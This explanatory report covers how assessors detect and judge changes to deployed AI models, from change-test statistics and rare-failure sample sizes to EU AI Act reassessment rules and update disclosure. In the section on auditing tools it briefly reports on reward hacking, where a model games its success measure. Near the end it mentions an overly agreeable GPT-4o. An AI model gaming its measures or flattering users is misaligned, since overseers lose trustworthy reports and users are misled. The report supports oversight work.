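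Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If *p* is the probability of a change, the uncertainty is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The assessor starts with 0.37 bits of uncertainty about whether the model has changed. About 0.07 bits remain if the tool raises no alarm, and 0.98 remain if it does, so an alarm leaves the assessor less sure than before the test. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.17 bits, so the test removes a little over half of the uncertainty on average. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* uses the same kind of average to value a medical test before a patient takes it.

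The starting estimate is itself uncertain. The rate of 0.86 counts only changes large enough to pass the study's strict threshold, so the 0.8% is the chance of a fairly large change. Endpoints also differ. OpenAI's had no detected change in 6.9 years of combined observation, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.43 a year. The smaller B3IT study by Chauvin and colleagues found eight changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 a year. The same test result means something different at each rate:

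| Starting estimate | Chance of a change in a month | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoints, highest plausible rate | 3.6% | 40% | 0.4% |
| All endpoints in the tracking study | 7.2% | 58% | 0.8% |
| Endpoints in the B3IT study | 20% | 82% | 2.6% |

The power and false alarm rate are assumptions too, and they cannot be read off an AUC, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds. Log probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915. If the scores of changed and unchanged models followed two bell curves of equal width, this would mean a power of about 62% at a 5% false alarm rate. A test that always recognised 83% of changes and did no better than chance on the rest would have the same AUC but a power of about 84% at the same false alarm rate. If the tool raised no alarm, the chance that the model had changed would be 3% in the first case and 1.3%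 in the second.

Some studies do report results at a fixed threshold. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor in 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the data shifted and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The remaining runs failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts. The false alarm rate ranged from 2% to 10%, depending on the classifier. If the bank's test performed like this, the chance that an alarm meant a change would be 77% at a false alarm rate of 2% and 40% at a rate of 10%.

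Taking more samples reduces false alarms and missed changes but never eliminates them. Chauvin and colleagues prove that when a change leaves only one of a border input's two tied tokens, the rates of these two errors add up to at least (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, where *n* is the number of samples taken on each date. This minimum is 6.25% with three samples and about 0.05% with ten.

### The cost of testing repeatedly

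An assessor who runs the test every hour runs it about 720 times a month. With a false alarm rate of 5%, that would produce about 36 false alarms, and staff would soon stop investigating the alarms. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI in health care, reports that people accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. Dividing 5% by 720 gives about 0.007% per test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month to 5% or less. But the correction also lowers the power of each test. If the scores follow bell curves, a test with 90% power at the old threshold has only about 19% at the new one, so it would usually miss a fault that lasted an hour.

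A lasting change is easier to catch because the test runs again every hour. If the noise is independent from hour to hour, the test will detect the change after about five hours on average, so a stricter threshold mainly delays detection. But repeating the test only helps if it missed the change because of noise. All 720 tests will miss a change that does not affect the tested outputs.

Methods used in practice have similar delays. The B3IT study required a shift to last four days. The tracking study compared the latest 24 hourly replies with the previous 24, so a change took up to a day to show its full effect. In the language model experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whose alarm rule already allows for repeated checks, the model answered about 3,500 questions between the risk passing the limit and the alarm.

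The same problem arises when an assessor tracks many measures at once, such as the length and language of the summaries and the debts they mention. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that people who receive alerts usually want to know what share are false. Statisticians call the expected share the false discovery rate, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it. With 20 measures and a target of 5%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. It then finds the largest p-value that is below its limit, and reports a change in that measure and in all those with smaller p-values. The Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with 0.25%.

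*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) compares the two in a simulation with 20 measures, five of which had really changed:

| Correction | Share of reported changes that were false | Share of real changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 99.8% |
| Bonferroni | 0.1% | 61% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4.8% | 91% |

Correcting for multiple tests cannot help if the tool's threshold is unsuitable. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors once a day for 30 days on data that had not changed. With the usual warning level of 0.2, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch contained 50 cases, on fewer than two days with 200 cases, and on none with 300. When 50 cases are divided into ten groups, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 for each input, which is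 close to the warning level. Another detector, based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), rarely raised a false alarm but also detected almost none of the real shifts. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without it.

### Whether the change mattered

After the test raises an alarm, there is a 58% chance that the service has changed. If a third of all changes made the summaries worse, the chance of a harmful change would be about 19%, but no one knows what share of this service's changes are harmful.

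To find out whether a particular change did harm, someone has to grade summaries from both versions, and this can take a large sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 3,679 trials per version, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. At two minutes per summary, grading both sets would take about 245 hours. Running both versions on the same applications could reduce the sample needed, because graders could concentrate on the summaries that differ, but the provider would have to keep the old version available.

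Ruling out a high failure rate in one version takes fewer trials than comparing two versions. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. An assessor may therefore be able to show that the new version meets a fixed limit, but not whether it is better or worse than the old one.

Inspecting the model's internals could suggest where to look for harm, but some apparent differences are false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that fine-tuning can also create false differences by rotating the direction in which a model represents a feature, because current dictionary methods cannot distinguish the rotated feature from a new one.

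### Whether the test covered the relevant behaviour

The requirement on invented defaults concerns a very rare failure. Suppose graders check *n* summaries and find no invented default. If the true failure rate is *p* and the summaries are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the assessor cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

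(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, an assessor who finds no failures in 300 summaries can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 summaries with no failures. If graders find one invented default, they need about 47,400 summaries in total to support the same limit.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying AI agents, traces the rule to work from 1934 and 1983, and cites a 1993 paper on how many trials it takes to demonstrate very small failure probabilities. But tests of AI models are often far too small to rule out rare failures. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 adversarial prompts. A model that failed once in 1,000 trials, ten times the bank's limit, would have a 59% chance of completing a test of that size without a failure. The largest of eight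 test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 700.

Kaur does not conclude that small tests are useless. The value of a clean result depends on how rare the failure is. If an assessor thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, a clean result on 520 prompts reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces it only to about 43%.

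Even 30,000 trials may be worth less than they appear. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to succeed or fail on all of them together. Kaur uses a standard approximation:

effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 prompts give about as much information as 8,800 independent ones, and the limit they support rises to about 1 in 2,900.

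A model that handles a prompt correctly once may still fail when the prompt is repeated. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found safety failures in about 5.5% of replies at a temperature of zero, and estimates based on a few replies per prompt were too low. Repeating a prompt shows how risky that prompt is, but graders estimating how often the bank's service fails overall learn more from a new application than from another summary of an old one.

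The trials also have to come from real use. Kaur points out that a clean test sets no limit on failures among cases unlike those tested. If every test application was typed, 30,000 clean summaries provide no evidence about handwritten ones. A random sample of real applications avoids this gap but may still include few cases of a particular kind. If 2% of applications are handwritten, a sample of 30,000 has about 600 of them, and a clean result limits their failure rate only to about 1 in 200. The service could meet the overall requirement and still invent defaults for handwritten applications far more often than 1 in 10,000.

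A test that is better at separating good models from bad ones needs fewer trials. Suppose an expert's attempt to provoke an invented default would succeed 90% of the time on a faulty model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. If the assessor initially thought the model was equally likely to be faulty or acceptable, one failed attempt would reduce the probability that it is faulty to 10%. Kaur uses the same rates as an illustration and notes that a passive test for a failure that occurs 1 time in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. To measure the expert's success rates, the assessor needs a model known to have the fault and one known to be acceptable. The expert's whole attempt counts as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the previous replies.

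### When two tools agree

Adding a second tool greatly reduces the remaining doubt only if it can detect changes that the first misses. Suppose each tool detects 90% of changes and has a false alarm rate of 5%, and neither raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, the chance of a change falls from 0.8% after one tool to about 0.09% after both. But if both tools miss the same 10% of changes, the chance stays at about 0.8%.

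Log probability tracking and B3IT both examine only the first token of a reply, so they can miss the same changes. Test sets can overlap too. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of adversarial prompts, with about 9,000 real user queries. Both sets covered a narrow and partly redundant range of requests that differed from ordinary use, so passing both is weaker evidence than passing two independent tests would be.

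Agreement on an alarm can be useful even when the tools miss the same changes. If their false alarms are independent, two alarms raise the probability of a change from 58% to about 97%. This doesn't apply if a harmless hardware change can trigger both tools. A tool that examines something different, such as graded samples of whole summaries, could reveal changes that both first-token tests miss.

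### Whether the finding will still hold tomorrow

Even a perfect test only covers the service up to the moment of the test. If changes arrive at random at the average rate in the tracking study, the 0.8% chance of a change grows to about 8% a month after the last test, 20% after three months and 58% after a year. Testing more often keeps this figure low. The calculation leaves out changes in the world, such as a new kind of loan that the model summarises badly.

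An update also reduces the value of earlier evidence about rare failures, because results from the old version might not apply to the new one. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 applications a month and grades every summary. Grading 30,000 would take 15 months, and at the average rate of updates, the model would have about a two-in-three chance of changing before then. The bank could save time by running the new version on old applications, but people would still have to grade the new summaries.

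Evidence of the model's identity is most useful here. If the provider can prove that the certified model produced each reply, the assessor can keep adding to the same count of clean summaries as long as the applications remain similar.

### What each kind of evidence settles

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output tests | Whether the tested outputs have shifted since the last check | The cause, any harm, and changes that leave the tested outputs alone |
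| Checks and proofs of identity | Whether the expected model is running, to the accuracy of the check or proof | Whether that model is still fit for use |
| Harm monitoring with labels | Whether the average error has passed an agreed limit, after some delay | Rare failures, harm to small groups, and the cause |
| Harm monitoring without labels | Whether cases that look risky have become more common | Harm that leaves inputs and outputs looking the same |
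| Inspection of internals | Which explanations of new behaviour are worth testing | Whether an apparent difference is real, and changes the method cannot represent |
| Human judgement | Whether a known change is acceptable, and sometimes problems no one thought to measure | Small or scattered changes, and how often the person is wrong |

Combining methods can answer more of the four questions than using any one alone. For the bank, hourly output tests with a strict threshold would detect most large updates within hours or days, and graded samples would show whether summaries had become much worse. The requirement on invented defaults would still be the hardest to confirm because it needs so many trials.

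### Whether tools improve assessors' decisions

An accurate test may not lead to better decisions, since someone has to interpret its report. Researchers have published very little on whether tools help human assessors decide if a changed system still meets its requirements. The closest recent evidence concerns people searching for faults in a single version of a system.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students to find failures in an AI shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 with tools that suggested prompts, identified failures and drafted reports. With the tools, the average success rate of their attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 students found no failures with or without them.

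Whether they improved anyone's judgement is much less clear. The detector reported a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, but only 51 of the students' attempts counted as successful. The students nevertheless entered the same type of failure as the detector in 96% of the exchanges it had flagged, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. Some students complained that the detector reported too much. Park and colleagues did not measure how often the students were wrong to agree with the detector. Most of the students had no experience of this work, so trained assessors might be more critical.

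Other studies have used AI agents instead of human assessors. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent did not benefit from some tools that produced useful evidence on their own, a problem they call the "tool-to-agent gap."

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that read a model's internals help an AI agent predict the model's behaviour. The agent saw an exchange with the model and had to predict whether an edit to it would change the behaviour. In one case, Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers gave two parameters neutral names. None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two target models. The tools' output did change the agent's answers, but the cases where it helped were offset by cases where it misled the agent or missed the relevant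 information. The researchers chose these tools because they had helped in earlier tests on models with planted faults, so success in those tests may not carry over to natural behaviour.

The material an AI auditor receives can also affect its findings. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports this effect for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Giving the auditor a codebase cut the odds of a higher reward-hacking score by about three quarters, while giving it transcripts from the audited model multiplied those odds by almost 25. The effect was not consistent for two other kinds of fault. An assessor who compares an AI auditor's scores from January and June should therefore give it the same kind of material both times.

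A direct study would give assessors pairs of system versions, some identical and others with known differences, including harmless ones. Half the assessors would use a change-detection tool and half would not. Comparing how often each group wrongly kept or withdrew a certificate would show how much the tool's report helped.

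## Deciding when a change calls for a new assessment

Suppose the bank's assessor knows exactly what a retraining did. The model's error rate fell from 10% to 9% for applicants overall, but rose from 12% to 14% for self-employed applicants. Someone still has to decide whether the certificate remains valid. The bank and the assessor could have agreed on a rule beforehand, for example that no group's error rate may rise by more than one percentage point, and this update would fail. They could also leave the decision to a person who judges each update individually. Existing laws combine the two approaches, and much of the dispute is about how much can be settled by rules in advance.

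### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists systems used in credit scoring, employment, education and law enforcement among them. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market or into service, and another after any "substantial modification".

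Under Article 3(23), as Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed, or does both. If the bank began to use its credit model to price health insurance, which is another use on the Act's list, the purpose would clearly have changed. Extending the model from car loans to mortgages is harder to classify, because both are forms of credit scoring.

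Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's general guide to product rules says the maker need not repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect. This may save little work after retraining, since the experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed warned that new data can affect any part of a system.

If another company makes the modification, it takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires that company to tell the original provider, so an assessor who relies on the original provider to report changes may never learn of the modification.

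### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were postponed partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to National Law Review, the Act's core requirements have not changed.

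A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore put its model into service in 2027, leave the design unchanged and stay outside these requirements, even if a recession later made the model's decisions much worse. The exemption gives providers a reason to delay redesigning old systems.

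The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The Commission was still preparing its guidance on substantial modification in June, when Schnurr's paper appeared.

### Updates that are hard to classify

Schnurr uses the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of candidates' videos, the modification is probably substantial. Schnurr considers four smaller changes less clear:

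- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, including senior ones.
- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

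A hash of the model file would reveal the retraining and the replacement but not the lower cut-off, which might affect more applicants than either.

It can also be unclear when a modification takes effect. If the bank sends a tenth of its applications to a new version to compare results, a regulator might see this as either research or use of a modified system. The Act's exemption for research before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems can run such tests under separate rules, which require a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

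Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria, with examples of changes that do and do not call for a new assessment, as European guidance on medical software already does. Numerical thresholds could help where feasible, but Schnurr thinks they would not remove the need for case-by-case judgement, and rigid criteria could soon be out of date. Schnurr also argues that routine updates should not normally require a new assessment, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. The paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could face fewer assessments under this approach, though the publisher states that they are not responsible for its content.

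### Agreeing on changes in advance

A provider can avoid some reassessments by describing future changes in the initial assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to systems that keep learning in use are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, for medical software. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, the plan states which changes the maker expects to make and which methods and controls will keep the software safe and effective through those changes. The maker must also monitor how the software performs in real use.

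Suppose a plan lets a maker retrain a stroke-detection model on images from new scanners and put each new version into use if it finds at least 90% of the blocked arteries in a fixed set of test scans. A version that also looks for lung disease would be outside the plan, however well it did on the test.

The two systems differ in who agrees to the limits. In the United States, the maker submits its plan to the regulator. For credit scoring, the AI Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so the same company may set the limits and judge whether its update stays within them. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A bank that listed only "retraining on new data" would barely constrain itself. A more useful plan would name the data, the tests, the groups of applicants to check and the largest acceptable loss for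 each.

Limits set in advance have advantages. Two assessors with the same results will reach the same decision, and they can do so within minutes. The provider also has to commit to the limits before it has spent money on an update, which would give it a reason to find the update acceptable.

But a plan can cover a change without covering all its effects. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four connected AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients for deterioration on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model under an agreed plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system uses the risk rating to set its alarm limits, with looser limits for low-risk patients. If the recalibration moves a patient from high to low risk, the ward system will wait longer before raising an alarm, although its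 vendor has changed nothing. Each system might pass its own test, so someone has to consider the hospital's systems together.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the bank's plan allows each update to raise the error rate for self-employed applicants by up to one percentage point. Five updates that each raise it by 0.8 points would all pass, but together they would raise it by four points. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to providers' work. The bank could also compare each new version with both the certified version and the previous one.

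### Thresholds for telling users

An update that needs no new assessment can still surprise users. Ferrario and Hatherley's three-part proposal, published in June 2026, is meant to reduce update opacity (users' inability to say why a new version answers differently) without announcing every change.

The provider first draws up a trustworthiness profile, which lists the qualities the system needs, such as accuracy, security and effective human oversight, and a way to measure each one. The measurements at time *t* form a list of numbers, **m**(*t*).

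The provider then divides the possible measurements into levels. In Ferrario and Hatherley's simplest example, accuracy is the only measure and the boundaries are at 68% and 90%. A fall from 95% to 91% leaves the system at the highest level, but a fall to 89% moves it down one. A change of level calls for action, such as restoring the old version or reassessing the system.

The last part concerns updates that leave the level the same. The provider measures how far the system has moved from its state at deployment, *t*₀, and applies this rule:

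if Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*t*)) > *ε*, tell users about the update

Here Δ is a measure of difference, such as the sum of the absolute changes, and *ε* is the disclosure threshold.

Ferrario and Hatherley prefer sharp boundaries between levels because they think a gradual scale would react to small fluctuations, but sharp boundaries can react to them too. If the true accuracy is 90.5% and the provider measures it on 1,000 random cases, the result will fall below a 90% boundary more than a quarter of the time. The provider needs to allow for this noise before treating a change of level as real.

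### The stroke example

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the proposal with an imaginary system for emergency stroke care. It reads brain scans and clinical data, then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring and re-evaluating them. Doctors have only minutes to act, so they rely on what they have learned about how the system behaves.

After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners alters the images. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly and the system stays at the highest level, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms. Borderline recommendations also change more often.

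The example gives no measurements, but suppose they were as follows:

| Measure | At deployment | After the update | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations, all patients | 92% | 93% | 1 |
| Correct recommendations, patients over 75 | 90% | 87% | 3 |
| Patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 30% | 38% | 8 |

The differences add up to 12 points. With a disclosure threshold of 10, the provider would have to tell the doctors who use the system. If the profile had included only the first measure, the difference would have been one point and the provider would not have had to tell them.

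Ferrario and Hatherley want a short notice in the program the doctors already use, warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Doctors could tap the notice to see a comparison of the two versions. Hospital managers would get a fuller summary, and auditors a complete record.

They then imagine that, four days after the update, a junior doctor who has not heard about it keeps under observation a patient who should have gone to the specialist centre. The patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Under the proposal, there would be a record that the provider had sent a notice and the hospital had acknowledged it. If the provider had decided not to send a notice because the change was below the threshold,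 it would be responsible for that decision.

Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested whether such notices help doctors make better decisions. The fixed starting point is also a drawback because, once the system has moved far enough from it, even an update that changes nothing further will trigger another notice. The provider could instead measure from the last version it told users about, and keep the original measurements for a separate check on gradual change.

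### Which steps need a value judgement

Software can do much of the work in the stroke example, but only after people have made several choices:

| Step | What software can do | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Draw up the profile | Suggest groups of patients for whom the versions differ | Which groups and harms to include |
| Set the levels | Learn boundaries from people's past decisions | How poor a result is unacceptable |
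| Set the disclosure threshold | Calculate the difference and apply the threshold | How large a change users need to know about |
| Tell users | Show the notice and record who has acknowledged it | What each group of users needs to know |
| Accept or reject the update | Count who gains and who loses | Whether the gains justify the losses |

Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can determine the right measures and thresholds, and say that providers must justify their choices for each system. Their proposal therefore moves much of the judgement earlier, to when providers choose those measures and thresholds.

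The last step is the hardest to automate. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 patients are over 75. With the figures above, the update gives a correct recommendation to 22 more younger patients and 12 fewer older ones. Software can report both numbers, but it cannot establish whether the gain justifies the loss. That depends partly on the consequences of each error, since a missed transfer may leave a patient disabled, while an unnecessary one may take a bed from someone else. It also depends on whether it is fair to make the system worse for a group it already served less well.

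A hospital could decide in advance to refuse any update that lowers accuracy for a patient group by more than two points. It would then reject this update, which lowers accuracy for older patients by three points. It would also reject an update that did the same harm to older patients but corrected all 40 errors the old version made on younger ones. Someone reviewing the case might find a better solution, such as keeping the old version for patients over 75.

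Case-by-case review is slow, reviewers may disagree, and people often approve an update that has made a system worse, as the experiment with the lava game showed. But reviewers can respond to an effect no one had thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did when they felt the agreeable version of GPT-4o was slightly off.

Preset limits are safer as grounds for stopping an update than for approving one. They mark changes that people have already agreed are serious, but an update that stays within all of them could still have caused a serious change that they don't measure. A provider could hold back any update that exceeds a limit until someone has reviewed it, and have people examine a random sample of the rest.

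### How long an assessment should last

These rules mostly take effect when someone changes the system, but a certificate can also become misleading while the system stays the same. Brecker and colleagues give the example of a model that perfectly predicted a bakery's sales of bread rolls three years ago but is probably wrong today. They argue that a long fixed validity period, such as three years, can give customers a false sense of security, even if it applies only while the system has not changed substantially.

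The time between assessments would depend on how quickly each system's inputs change and how much this affects its results. Assessors would watch for causes of change such as ageing cameras, different lighting and people using the system in unexpected ways. Reassessment would then be continuous or follow particular events, called triggers.

One objection is that assessors may not know what should trigger a new assessment, especially for a self-learning system, which may start a round of learning without anyone deciding it should. The other objection is that assessments take time and money. If a full re-examination takes two weeks and the model learns every night, the assessors can examine only about one version in 14. The provider also cannot tell how long a new certificate will last, so it may not know whether the assessment is worth paying for.

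Brecker and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that assessors examine a sample of versions or use automated methods, and that society may have to accept some risk to benefit from self-learning systems. They also point out that regulators and customers often treat systems that never learn as safer, although these can become outdated too.

Uncertainty about triggers is a reason to give each assessment an expiry date as well. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. A fixed date prompts a reassessment even if every monitoring tool has missed a problem, but it is slow when used alone. If a change is equally likely on any day of the year, the next annual audit will come six months later on average. The bank could reassess its model after a major update, after its error rate passed an agreed limit, or after a year, whichever came first.

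### Continuous assessment

The AI Act requires a form of continuous assessment. Under Article 72, reproduced in the European Union's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. The effort should be proportionate to the risks. The Commission has to publish guidance, including a template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk requirements apply to providers of credit-scoring systems.

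Software could do much of this monitoring. For the bank, it could record each new version, run the agreed tests, track the error rate as loans are repaid and compare every result with the certificate's limits. But software can check only requirements that someone has made measurable. It can check "No more than 15% of decisions may be wrong" once the outcomes are known. Before it can check "The model must treat applicants fairly", people have to choose which groups to compare and how large a difference to allow.

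Existing certificates may not answer these questions either. Brecker and colleagues mention ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that independent bodies can use to certify how an organisation manages AI. A bank could have a well-run process for monitoring its models and still use a model that misjudges too many self-employed applicants.

People also have to decide what happens when a model fails an automated check. The bank could suspend the model's certificate immediately, which would protect applicants from a faulty model but might stop lending because of a false alarm. It could instead keep using the model while someone investigated, but more applicants might receive wrong decisions. A sensible choice depends on how reliable the check is, how serious the suspected fault would be and whether loan officers could take over the decisions for a few days.
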